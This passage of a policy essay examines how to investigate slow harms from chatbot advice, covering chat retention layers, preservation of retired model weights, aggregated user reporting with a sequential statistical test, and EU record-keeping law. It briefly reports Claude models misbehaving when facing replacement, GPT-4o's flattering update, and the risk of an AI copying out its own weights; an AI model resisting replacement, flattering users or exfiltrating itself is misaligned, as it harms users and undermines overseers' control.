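Longer storage would help people who discover an injury after their chat would otherwise have been deleted. With the chat log, the doctors in the bromide case could have read what ChatGPT told their patient, and OpenAI could have looked for other people who received the same advice and warned them. Searching stored chats this way raises its own problems.

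Developers may also need the evidence. Nelson's log contains ChatGPT's warnings as well as its advice on doses. Without the log, OpenAI would have struggled to rebut a claim that ChatGPT never warned him. A retention rule for every conversation would be fairer than letting either side decide afterwards what to keep.

Keeping chat logs longer puts users' privacy at risk. People tell chatbots about their finances, illnesses and relationships, and businesses enter trade secrets. A company that kept chats for three years instead of 30 days would hold about 36 times as many at any time, and a thief could steal them all in one breach. Strict access controls reduce the risk of theft, but a court or government can still order the company to hand over the chats.

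The Times disputes that its request endangered anyone. Its spokesperson told Fox News that OpenAI would anonymise the sample and that a protective order would restrict its use (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*). Those are real safeguards, but removing a name often doesn't make a conversation anonymous. Someone who describes a rare illness, their job and a recent divorce may be easy to recognise. If OpenAI removes all of those details, an investigator may no longer be able to tell whether the chatbot's advice was reasonable.

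People might also stop asking sensitive questions if they knew they could never delete the answers. OpenAI argues that users speak more freely when they control their data. This is plausible, and it matters for safety, because someone considering suicide may confide in a chatbot before telling anybody else. But OpenAI also benefits from deletion, since keeping fewer records means it has less evidence to hand over to people who sue it.

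Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, was sceptical of OpenAI's position for a different reason. He said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. He also described a basic principle of data protection, that companies shouldn't keep data longer than they need it. Investigating injuries is a legitimate need, but it involves only a tiny share of conversations, so it is a weak justification for storing the full text of all of them for years.

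Wang's order overrode privacy law while the lawsuit was in progress, although the later agreement released European data from the order. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan conclude in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for destroying evidence. They expect judges to prefer that companies set the data aside, and to narrow the demand after learning more about its cost.

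### Keeping a little about every conversation

A better approach is to store a small record of every conversation for years and keep the full text of only a few. The periods below are suggestions.

| Layer | Contents | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Durable record | Time, exact model version, hash of the system prompt, settings, safety scores and tools used | At least 7 years |
| Full text | Conversations that a system flagged or a person reported | 2 years, or longer during an investigation |
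| Signed copy | The whole conversation and its durable record, held by the user | As long as the user wants |
| Legal hold | Everything relevant that still exists when someone makes a claim | Until the claim ends |

**The durable record** identifies the system that answered without storing what anyone wrote. It includes a *hash* of the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one, so if two conversations have the same system-prompt hash, the model almost certainly had the same instructions in both. The developer must also keep a copy of each system prompt, because nobody can recover the text from the hash.

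Ezell and colleagues list the settings an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident, including the temperature and the random seed, a number that determines the random choices a model makes. They also want developers to keep a change log for each version, covering its training data, feedback and surrounding code. Without that log, an investigator would learn very little from the version number of a model that left service years ago.

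Storage is not a serious obstacle. At 500 bytes per record, a service that gave a billion answers a day would produce about 180 terabytes a year, which is little for a company that runs large data centres.

The record still carries some privacy risk, because a high score for self-harm is sensitive health information even without the conversation. The developer could give each record a random number, share it only with the user, and store no link to an account. A thief would then find it much harder to connect scores to people, but a user who lost the number could never find the record. Keeping the link between record and account in a separate, restricted system is probably the better compromise, because few people would save a number for a harm they don't expect.

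Companies already keep parts of such a record. In 2024 Anthropic said it stored safety scores for seven years for all its products, but its current pages mention only flagged conversations. If its practice changed along with the wording, Anthropic no longer keeps even a score for conversations that aren't flagged.

Investigators still need the **full text** to explain why something went wrong. Ezell and colleagues match each kind of evidence to the causes it can reveal. The user's messages and any outside material show whether the request was unclear or a web page misled the model. The model's replies and written reasoning can show whether it overlooked a warning or misunderstood the question. The durable record contains none of this, so investigators can use it to identify which system answered, but rarely to explain why it answered badly.

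The company does not have to store the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which business customers can keep their conversations on their own infrastructure. Automatic checks look for misuse across related conversations, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI designed the system to detect misuse, but it could also provide the text to someone investigating an injury that surfaces late, if the customer keeps the text long enough.

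**The signed copy** gives individual users something similar. The developer's software would:

1. combine the conversation with its durable record and calculate a hash of the result
2. sign the hash with a secret key that only the developer has
3. save the conversation, record and signature to the user's device

Anyone could later use the developer's public key to confirm that the text had not changed. OpenAI couldn't credibly call it a forgery, and the user couldn't secretly remove a warning. Numbering the messages would also reveal whether the user had left some out. The copy should save automatically, because hardly anyone would choose to download a record of a routine conversation, such as a question about vitamins.

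A legal hold stops deletion once someone makes a claim. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. OpenAI estimated that it would need months of engineering work, which suggests that this is hard to add later.

### A harmful answer that nobody flagged

In an invented case, a woman asks a chatbot in March 2027 what to take for tingling in her wrists, and it recommends 300 mg of vitamin B6 a day. Doses that high can damage nerves over months. The safety system classifies the chat as an ordinary question about vitamins and doesn't flag it. She later deletes the chat, and the company erases it within 30 days. In March 2028 a neurologist finds nerve damage and asks about supplements.

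Two of the four layers are no help. Nobody flagged or reported the conversation, so the company never kept the full text, and a legal hold in 2028 comes eleven months too late. The result depends on which other records survived.

| What survived | Which version answered? | What did it recommend? |
|---|---|---|
| The signed copy | Known | Known |
| Only the durable record | Known, if she remembers roughly when she asked | An estimate from replay tests |
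| Neither | An estimate from how many people used each version | An estimate from replay tests |

The durable record would have shown whether the man with bromism used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but not whether the chatbot had suggested bromide for his food or only for cleaning. The record's safety scores wouldn't help much in the vitamin case either, because a system that didn't detect the danger in 2027 would have scored the answer as harmless.

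The design therefore needs a fifth layer, a random sample of unflagged conversations that the company stores for several years without names. Suppose the company keeps one conversation in a thousand, and 5,000 people received the same advice about vitamin B6. The sample would contain about five of those conversations on average, with a 99 percent chance of at least one. Investigators could confirm that the version gave such advice and use real questions in a replay test. They would have only a one in a thousand chance of finding the woman's own conversation.

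A sample that left out chats users had deleted would have the bias the publishers feared, but including them would mean keeping text that somebody wanted erased. Google already keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes them. A company that adopted the same rule for a random sample should tell users before they start typing and let them opt out, even though this would make the sample less representative.

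If the woman has no signed copy, her case depends on a replay test of the 2027 version, which is possible only if the company still has that version's weights.

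## Anthropic's preserved models: what keeping retired weights makes possible

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all models it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers all models it uses significantly inside the company from then on.

Anthropic will also write a report on each model it deprecates. Staff will interview the model about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses and add their own analysis of its deployment. The commitment doesn't require the report to list known faults or users' complaints. That information would be more useful to someone investigating an injury.

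Anthropic gives four reasons for the policy:

- In tests, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement.
- Some users prefer an older model.
- Researchers can't study a model they can't run.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain".

Anthropic's stated reasons for preserving model weights do not include investigating harm to people. The closest is research on past models. Haggstrom thinks Anthropic should not have made the commitment to preserve them, but in *On model weight preservation* he calls this reason fairly uncontroversial.

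A company's reasons for preserving weights affect what else it keeps. A company that preserves them out of concern for the model has little reason to preserve the filters around it. Some of these reasons may also weaken. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that newer models are much less averse to being retired than older ones, though she suspects this is a sign of damage.

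Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Outsiders can request access to it through the API, and Anthropic intends to grant access "liberally", according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not promised the same access to other models, including the six it retired between February and August 2026. It says only that it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

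In their deprecation notices, OpenAI and Google do not commit to keeping retired weights. Google describes retired models as "permanently deactivated", but both companies may still keep the weights privately. *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, calls for a published policy on what happens to weights. A Dutch developer's *Proposal: Model Escrow and Sunset Open-Weight Release for Gemini 2.5* asks Google to release that model's weights under a research licence when it shuts the model down.

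### How long models stay in service

The companies' own pages give these dates for nine models:

| Model | Start | End of API service | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 (scheduled) | 40 months |
| GPT-4o (original version) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 (scheduled) | 29 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
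| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks |

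The OpenAI end dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* as it stood in August 2026. For GPT-4 and the last three Claude models, the start date is the one in the version's name, which can be slightly earlier than the release.

The median lifespan is 13 months. The table can't show whether lifespans are shrinking, because it includes only models with an end date. Gemini 3.7 Flash appears because Google replaced it so quickly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, was still running in September 2026.

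If people use a model evenly throughout its life, the share of its outputs whose harm comes to light while it is still in service is:

share = 1 − (discovery lag ÷ time in service)

For a model that lasts 13 months and a harm that takes three months to discover, like the bromide poisoning, the share is 77 percent. The median security flaw in human-written code lasts almost three years. Only GPT-4 was in service longer, and its share would be 12 percent. None of the nine models lasted 4.2 years, the median time for a safety problem with a new drug to emerge, or the 15 years or more that the DES cancers took to appear.

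Investigators can lose access before a model retires. Google blocks new users from a model on its cloud platform one month before the model's retirement date. Since 18 September 2026, Google has also limited the Gemini 2.5 models in its API to people who had used them before. A researcher who first heard of a harm in October and had never used the model could have been unable to test it, even though it was still running.

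The lawyers in the GPT-4o cases also have a deadline, because OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the last two general-purpose GPT-4o versions in its API on 14 January 2027. Three months' notice is half of what OpenAI normally gives for generally available models.

### What old weights make possible

Besides running replay tests, a developer can use stored weights to look for faults that nobody knew about when the model was released. For example, if OpenAI kept every version of GPT-4o, it could run a newer sycophancy test on all of them and see which update made the problem worse.

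The same test can show whether a replacement has the fault. Suppose the developer in the invented vitamin B6 case puts a question about tingling wrists to three versions, 200 times each:

| Version | Replies that recommend 300 mg a day |
|---|---|
| The version before | 0 |
| The version the woman used | 24 |
| The current version | 22 |

The version the woman used was the first to give the dangerous advice often. The current model gives it about as often, so the developer would need to fix that model and warn its users.

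If both versions give the same bad advice in the same situations, analysts also have more reason to combine the injury reports about them. But the test can't show why the current version has the fault. It may have learned the advice from the same training data as the older model, or from text the older model wrote, and only the developer's training records could settle that.

Someone with the weights also has more control over how a model runs than an API customer does. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version it released on 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated the same setting in July. An outsider may now be unable to reproduce an app that ran an old model at an unusual temperature, but the model's developer could still do so with the weights.

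### What the weights leave out

A model's weights don't include the system prompt, filters, memory, tools or serving software it ran with, and companies retire these too. OpenAI removed an older model for screening content in October 2025. In February 2026 it dropped a tool for running commands that worked with only one of its coding models. It also set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its store of customers' reusable prompts and its platform for customers' own tests. OpenAI normally shuts down customised versions of its models along with the models they are based on.

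Changing a product's tools can change the kinds of mistakes it makes. The May 2026 version of Google's Antigravity coding agent edited a file by rewriting all of it. The September version replaces only selected lines, according to Google. If the older agent accidentally deleted a security check during a rewrite, an investigator who gave the same model the newer tools might never see the error.

Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a business that logs only the model name it requested will have the wrong model in its records. Requests to Anthropic's retired models fail instead, which is less convenient for customers but prevents this error in the records an investigation would use.

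A complete archive would therefore contain much more than Anthropic has promised to keep:

| Part of the archive | Why investigators need it | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of every version, including minor updates | To run the model that gave the answer | Covers released models but doesn't mention minor updates |
| Serving software and default settings | To run it as it ran at the time | Not mentioned |
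| System prompts, filters, tools and memory features, with dates | To rebuild the product as it was on a given day | Not mentioned |
| Dates when names pointed to each version, and each version's share of use | To work out which version a user probably had | Not mentioned |
| Test results, complaints and known faults | To see what the developer knew | Partly, in the report on the model |
| Sample questions with the live product's replies | To check that the restored product behaves like the original | Not mentioned |

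Minor updates are easy to overlook. vale.rocks' *AI model history is being lost* warns that companies may keep only the final product and lose the steps before it. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o was in use for less than a week, and a company could easily decide such a version wasn't worth keeping.

The sample replies have to come from the live product, so the developer must collect them before it retires the model. They should include the one-word answers that can serve as a model's fingerprint. Without the samples, a developer that restored the weights could have no way of noticing that a change in the serving software had altered the model's behaviour.

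An archive of retired weights does not include the user's conversation, and how long the company has a copy depends on how long it keeps chats. If the company has deleted the conversation, investigators would have to use the person's own copy or reconstruct the question.

### Who would run the tests?

The developer can most easily run a retired model, but it may be the defendant. Opus 3 shows that outsiders can question a retired model without receiving its weights. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so a model can sometimes still be run after it is retired from the standard API.

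A court-appointed expert, a regulator or a university team could write the questions and decide in advance which replies count as harmful. These outsiders would first compare the archived model's fingerprint with the one recorded before retirement, and the developer would then run the questions on the model. The outsiders should receive every reply, because a developer that chose which ones to share could make a dangerous model look safe.

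### Arguments for deleting a model

Haggstrom opposes Anthropic's promise to keep retired weights because someone might misuse them. He imagines a model that turns out, months after release, to be extremely good at building biological weapons or breaking into computers. Keeping its weights might be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. A reader's comment on his essay suggests moving such a model to a secure site with no network connection, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date.

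Offline storage answers much of this objection, because a single offline copy is a smaller target than the many connected machines that hold a model's weights while it is in service. If the company destroyed the weights after two years, it could no longer test the model when the median security flaw in code it wrote came to light. That loss may be worth accepting for a few exceptionally dangerous models, but Haggstrom's argument gives no reason to delete a model whose worst known fault is bad advice about vitamins. Before deleting a dangerous model, the developer could ask it a broad set of ordinary questions about health, money and code, and keep the replies.

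Cost is a weaker objection. Anthropic calls keeping the weights a "low-cost first step" and says the expense comes from serving models to the public, a cost that grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take up two terabytes, so a hundred of them would take up about 200 terabytes, roughly as much as a year of the durable records proposed above.

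Restarting an old model costs more than storing it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* welcomed the promise to preserve weights. One of its readers on LessWrong thought that running old models from time to time would cost nearly as much as running them permanently. Another replied that a monthly run would need very little computing, but that reinstalling the software could be difficult. Investigators need only occasional runs, and a developer would avoid most of the difficulty by archiving the software in working order.

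A bereaved family might understandably want the developer to destroy the model they blame for a death. But deleting it would also destroy evidence that the next family needs, and a developer facing several lawsuits might be glad to agree. Taking the model out of service already protects users. A court could prohibit further use except for investigations, and postpone a decision on deletion until the related cases end.

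Anthropic's promise also lasts only as long as the company does. If an answer given in 2026 caused a harm that took as long to surface as the DES cancers, Anthropic would have to survive until at least 2041. Mowshowitz suggests arranging for others to keep the weights if the company closes, until it is safe to release them. An independent archive could hold an encrypted copy while a separate trustee held the key, so that neither could use the model alone. Even if the company survives, a new owner or management could abandon the promise because it is voluntary.

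### Models that anyone can keep

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights for anyone to download. As vale.rocks points out, people who run such models on their own machines are unaffected when a company retires its service. Google has published the weights of its Gemma 4 models, so a researcher can save a copy today and test it in 2040 without Google's permission.

However, nobody can recall an open-weight model. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the US government forced Claude Fable 5 out of service in June 2026. The government could do this because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, people who had downloaded them could have kept using the model.

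When an open model causes a slow harm, new injuries can continue long after someone discovers the cause. If a closed model gives bad advice about vitamins, retiring it stops the advice. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but every business that runs the old one has to install it, and many won't hear about the problem.

Attribution is also harder in some ways for open models, because anyone can retrain them, remove their safeguards or rename them. The original weights may therefore behave quite differently from the copy that harmed someone. Investigators could check for this if the business that ran the copy recorded a hash of its weights file, which they could compare with the hash of the published one. The original developer usually has no logs from these copies and no list of their users, so it may learn of a harm only if a user reports it.

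## Collecting users' reports: when many complaints show a real harm

If forty people with nerve damage all remember a chatbot's advice about vitamins, their reports are much harder to dismiss than one person's, but only if somebody collects them in one place. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe how such a system could work for AI. They first published the proposal in June 2025 and know of no such public system in mainstream use.

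### Who reports, and who acts

In *aggregated individual reporting*, people describe their own experiences with one AI system, an administrator pools the reports as they arrive, and certain results lead to action. Existing incident databases cover all AI systems, so they rarely contain enough similar cases to show how one product behaves.

Anyone the system affects could report, including users' friends and relatives. Their reports matter for late harms because the injured person may have died or may not recognise the problem. A report could concern a single reply or weeks of conversation, with or without a transcript. If the administrator knows which harm to look for, it can apply a statistical test. Otherwise, it can use software to group similarly worded reports, then read each group.

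| Who runs the system | Example | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT | Check its own records, and change or withdraw the model | May ignore or hide the results |
| An organisation that uses the AI | A hospital collects doctors' reports about AI note-taking software | Change how staff use it and press the developer for a fix | Can't change the model itself |
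| An outside body | A regulator or charity collects reports about a bank's lending software | Publicise the problem or help bring a legal case | Knows little beyond the reports, and may run out of money |

Collecting complaints achieves little unless someone analyzes them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from the complaints as a whole, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. By contrast, staff at the US system for reporting vaccine side effects look for side effects that people report unusually often, and they have found several that way.

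Some of this pooling happened on social media after GPT-4o's over-flattering update in April 2025, when thousands of people shared examples of the same fault. Around the same time, Reddit users described partners and relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Harm that develops this slowly can rarely be shown in a funny screenshot. OpenAI responded less decisively to these accounts. The problem was harder to fix, but the researchers suspect it also mattered that the accounts reached the public as individual stories.

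### A test that can run after every report

Jessica Dai, the proposal's lead author, had already developed a test for reports with other colleagues. The test, described in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. Unlike the proportional reporting ratio for medicines, it requires the administrator to know who the users are.

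Suppose people over 65 make up 20 percent of a chatbot's users but send half of the complaints about medical advice. With only ten complaints, this could be chance. An administrator could wait for more but would want to check after each one, and ordinary statistical tests aren't reliable when repeated this way. An administrator who runs a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate after every complaint will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

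The researchers' preferred method works like a series of bets. The group's score starts at 1 and changes with each report:

new score = old score × [1 + λ(x − βp)]

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the group's share of users. β is how much over-representation the administrator will tolerate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each report counts. If the group's true share of reports is no more than βp, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the administrator checks it. An administrator who tests several groups multiplies the 1/α threshold by the number of groups.

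Suppose β is 1.5 in the example, so the administrator tolerates a share of up to 30 percent. If λ is fixed at 1 for simplicity (the researchers adjust it as reports arrive), each report from someone over 65 multiplies the score by 1.7, and every other report multiplies it by 0.7. With five age groups and a 10 percent chance of any false alarm, the threshold is 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50.

| Reports so far | From people over 65 | Score |
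|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 20 | 32 |
| 46 | 23 | 55 (alarm) |

If only 6 of the first 20 reports had come from people over 65, the score would have fallen to 0.16.

An alarm shows that a group sends more than its share of reports, but this may be only because its members complain more readily. The researchers therefore assume that the group reports its harms at most b times as readily as the average user. Its risk is then at least β ÷ b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the group's risk is at least 40 percent above average.

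### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Some young men developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Dai and colleagues ran their test on the US reports in the order they arrived in 2021, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. The table gives the date of each alarm and the number of myocarditis reports before it.

| Tolerated over-representation | Males aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
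|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| 2.5 times | 69 (28 March) | 259 (11 May) |
| 3 times | 80 (5 April) | 302 (15 May) |

Later studies with more data confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group. But for the test, the researchers had selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, and doctors' case studies had first drawn attention to it. The result therefore shows that the test can quickly identify who is most at risk once somebody suspects a particular harm, but not that it would have discovered the harm.

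The second trial used real mortgage refusals from 2019 and simulated complaints to find groups whose financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. When financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting method needed an average of 638 reports to raise an alarm at β = 1.2, and over 16,000 at β = 1.8. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later.

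They also tried the opposite case, in which the applicants with the weakest finances complained most. At β = 1.6, the betting method still picked out groups with about 1.7 times the average risk. A faster method, whose guarantee against false alarms is only approximate, needed 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk. An administrator who used the faster method to save time could easily blame the wrong product.

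### Which version should get the blame?

To use this test for late harms, an administrator can treat each model version as a group. Each report needs the date of use as well as the date of the harm. Users rarely know the version, so the form should ask them to let the developer look it up from their account. If someone used several versions, the report should list them all.

Without the date of use, the current model can get the blame for its predecessor's mistakes. Suppose one version runs throughout 2027 and causes ten injuries a month. Its replacement runs throughout 2028, has the same number of users and causes two a month. Every injury takes six months to surface, and the victim reports it immediately. At the end of 2028, an analyst could count the reports in three ways:

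| Method of counting | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| By date of report | 60 | 72 |
| By date of use | 120 | 12 |
| By date of use, first six months of each version | 60 | 12 |

The first method makes the new version look 20 percent worse, although the old one caused five times as many injuries. The second exaggerates the improvement because of right truncation. Only the third, which compares the versions at the same age, gives the correct ratio.

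The test's expected shares need the same correction. If the two versions were equally harmful, the old version would account for two thirds of the reports by the end of 2028, because all 12 months of its injuries would have surfaced, compared with only six months of the new version's. An analyst who expected half would wrongly conclude that the old version was more dangerous.

Versions with few users are harder to test. If two groups are over-represented to the same degree, the method tends to flag the larger one first.

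### An early signal on Reddit

Public posts can partly replace a reporting system that nobody has built. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or feeling attached to it began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. A similar running test would have raised an alert about the therapy posts by 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

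The alert depended on how well the software described the topic. When the software used descriptions it had learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, it never raised an alert. The October alert relied on descriptions from April 2024. The researchers also chose to test therapy after they knew it had become important.

The rise also shows a change in what people posted about, which is not the same as harm. About a fifth of the therapy posts told personal stories of how ChatGPT had helped. The researchers don't claim that GPT-4o caused the rise, since OpenAI introduced other features, such as memory, around the same time.

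Their method lets an analyst restart the tests whenever a new model comes out. Restarting helps detect a quick reaction to the new model, but for a slow harm it would repeat the mistake of counting by date of report, unless users mention in their posts when the conversations took place.

### Searching old conversations

Reports come only from people who have connected an injury with the chatbot. Once a pattern is clear, the developer can run a new detector over the conversations it has kept to look for everyone else who received the same advice.

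Rare harms are hard to find because false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Suppose a company has 100 million stored chats, and 500 of them recommend a dangerous dose of vitamin B6. A detector that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags one harmless chat in 10,000 will return 450 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. The company could narrow the search to chats that mention the vitamin, then have a more accurate model or a person check the results before warning anyone.

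OpenAI reportedly agreed to a search of its old cases after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and staff reviewed it, but did not alert the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI also discovered a second account that its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

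In March, the minister said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to apply the new standards to previously flagged cases, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026) noted that the company had not confirmed this at the time, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any results. The review concerned what users might do, not injuries from ChatGPT's advice, but the method of applying new standards to old cases is the same. It would miss the vitamin case because it would cover only conversations that OpenAI had already flagged.

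### Summaries instead of transcripts

A developer can also look for patterns without having staff read people's chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. An AI model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Anthropic instructs the models to leave out private details, and the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations and removes any description that still contains private information.

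Clio assigned 94 percent of 19,476 artificial conversations to the correct broad topic. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at the same rate 100 million would cost about $49,000.

Anthropic used Clio to find gaps in its automatic filters by looking for groups of conversations that a model rated as worrying but the filters rarely flagged. The filters missed many translations of sexually explicit text. A similar comparison could reveal bad medical advice that no filter covers, provided the model rates the advice as dangerous.

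For safety work, however, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can link results to accounts. This lets them act on what they find, but gives users less privacy. Even the ordinary summaries may not be completely safe, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from this kind of output.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find rare behaviour, prove that a problem is absent, or track what happens after a conversation ends. The last limit matters most for late harms. Clio might show that thousands of people asked about tingling wrists, but only reports or medical records could show that some of them later developed nerve damage. A summary may also leave out the recommended dose, so a company that kept only summaries might not be able to search for it later.

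### Can anyone trust the reports?

Publicity can distort these reports, as it did for rofecoxib. Suppose a model version handles 20 percent of use and is no more harmful than the others, but news stories make its users three times as likely to report an injury. Its share of reports will rise to 43 percent, more than twice what the administrator expects. Setting β above 2.1 would prevent a false alarm, but it would also hide a version that was twice as harmful. It is better to check whether the excess also appears among people who told a doctor about the chatbot before the stories came out.

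Coordinated false reports are a more serious threat to the test. In the example with users over 65, eight people who lied about their age and sent the first eight reports would push the score to 70 and set off the alarm. A developer can check whether an account contains the reported conversation, and an outside body could ask for a signed copy of it. But many real victims, like the man with bromism, have no record, so an administrator should analyse unverified reports separately instead of rejecting them. Dai and colleagues accept that false and biased reports are a serious concern, and think only a working system can show how serious.

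Many victims will never report anything, and some won't know the reporting system exists. The proposal includes a button that users could press during or after a conversation, but this wouldn't help detect an injury that appears a year later. A developer could instead contact a random sample of past users after several months and ask about their health. Neither approach would reveal a harm that the victims can't notice, such as the possible loss of skill among the Polish doctors.

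### Why companies may prefer not to know

A developer that records harms creates evidence that its opponents can use in court. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) sees this as a major reason companies don't share incidents. He founded the AI Incident Database and hoped companies would contribute to a common record, but after eight years they have not done so on the scale he wanted. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which can serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

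McGregor suggests that a company's own lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without increasing its liability. This could make the next model safer but does little for people already injured. If the engineers are told only to add a warning about vitamin doses, an injured user may never learn how many complaints came before the warning. An outside administrator would keep its own record of complaints, though it would still need the developer to identify the model versions involved.

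Developers may also do nothing about the reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that only 5.8 percent of new incidents in the AI Incident Database had received an official response since editors began tracking responses in 2023. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even when a large technology company had both built and operated the system, so knowing who is responsible is not enough to get a response.

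Pooled reports can force a change from outside. Dai and colleagues cite FairFare, a project that collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped them organise and led to changes in the law. By contrast, YouTube responded publicly to a similar project about its video recommendations but never disclosed whether it had changed them.

An administrator can make inaction harder by announcing in advance which result will trigger which response. For example, a developer could promise to run a replay test and search stored chats within 30 days of an alarm about one version. Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators could use their existing powers to deal with some of the problems that reports uncover. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would go further and create a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the bill's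 details and advises governments to start with security incidents, which are less controversial. Starting there would delay the reporting of slow injuries from bad advice.

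## European law: six months of logs, twenty-five years of liability

The US Congress is still considering a bill on incident reporting, but the European Union already has a law, the AI Act of 2024, that requires it for some AI systems. The act also sets rules on monitoring and records. It will let companies delete some logs after six months, but a separate law, the Product Liability Directive, gives some victims up to 25 years to sue a manufacturer for compensation.

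### Who has to keep records

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. These are either used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or part of products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission puts chatbots in a lighter category, where the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Commission also cites an estimate, made when it was preparing the Act, that 85 percent of AI systems would have no duties under it.

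The logging rules would therefore cover a lender's credit-scoring model, and probably the Polish doctors' colonoscopy software, but not an ordinary chatbot like the one the man with bromism consulted.

| Duty | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Keep them for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
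| Technical documentation (Article 18) | Keep it for ten years after the system's release | The same |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | 2 August 2026 |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Report them within 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2026 |
| Incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) | Track, document and report them "without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |

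The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the first two duties by 12 to 16 months. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026.

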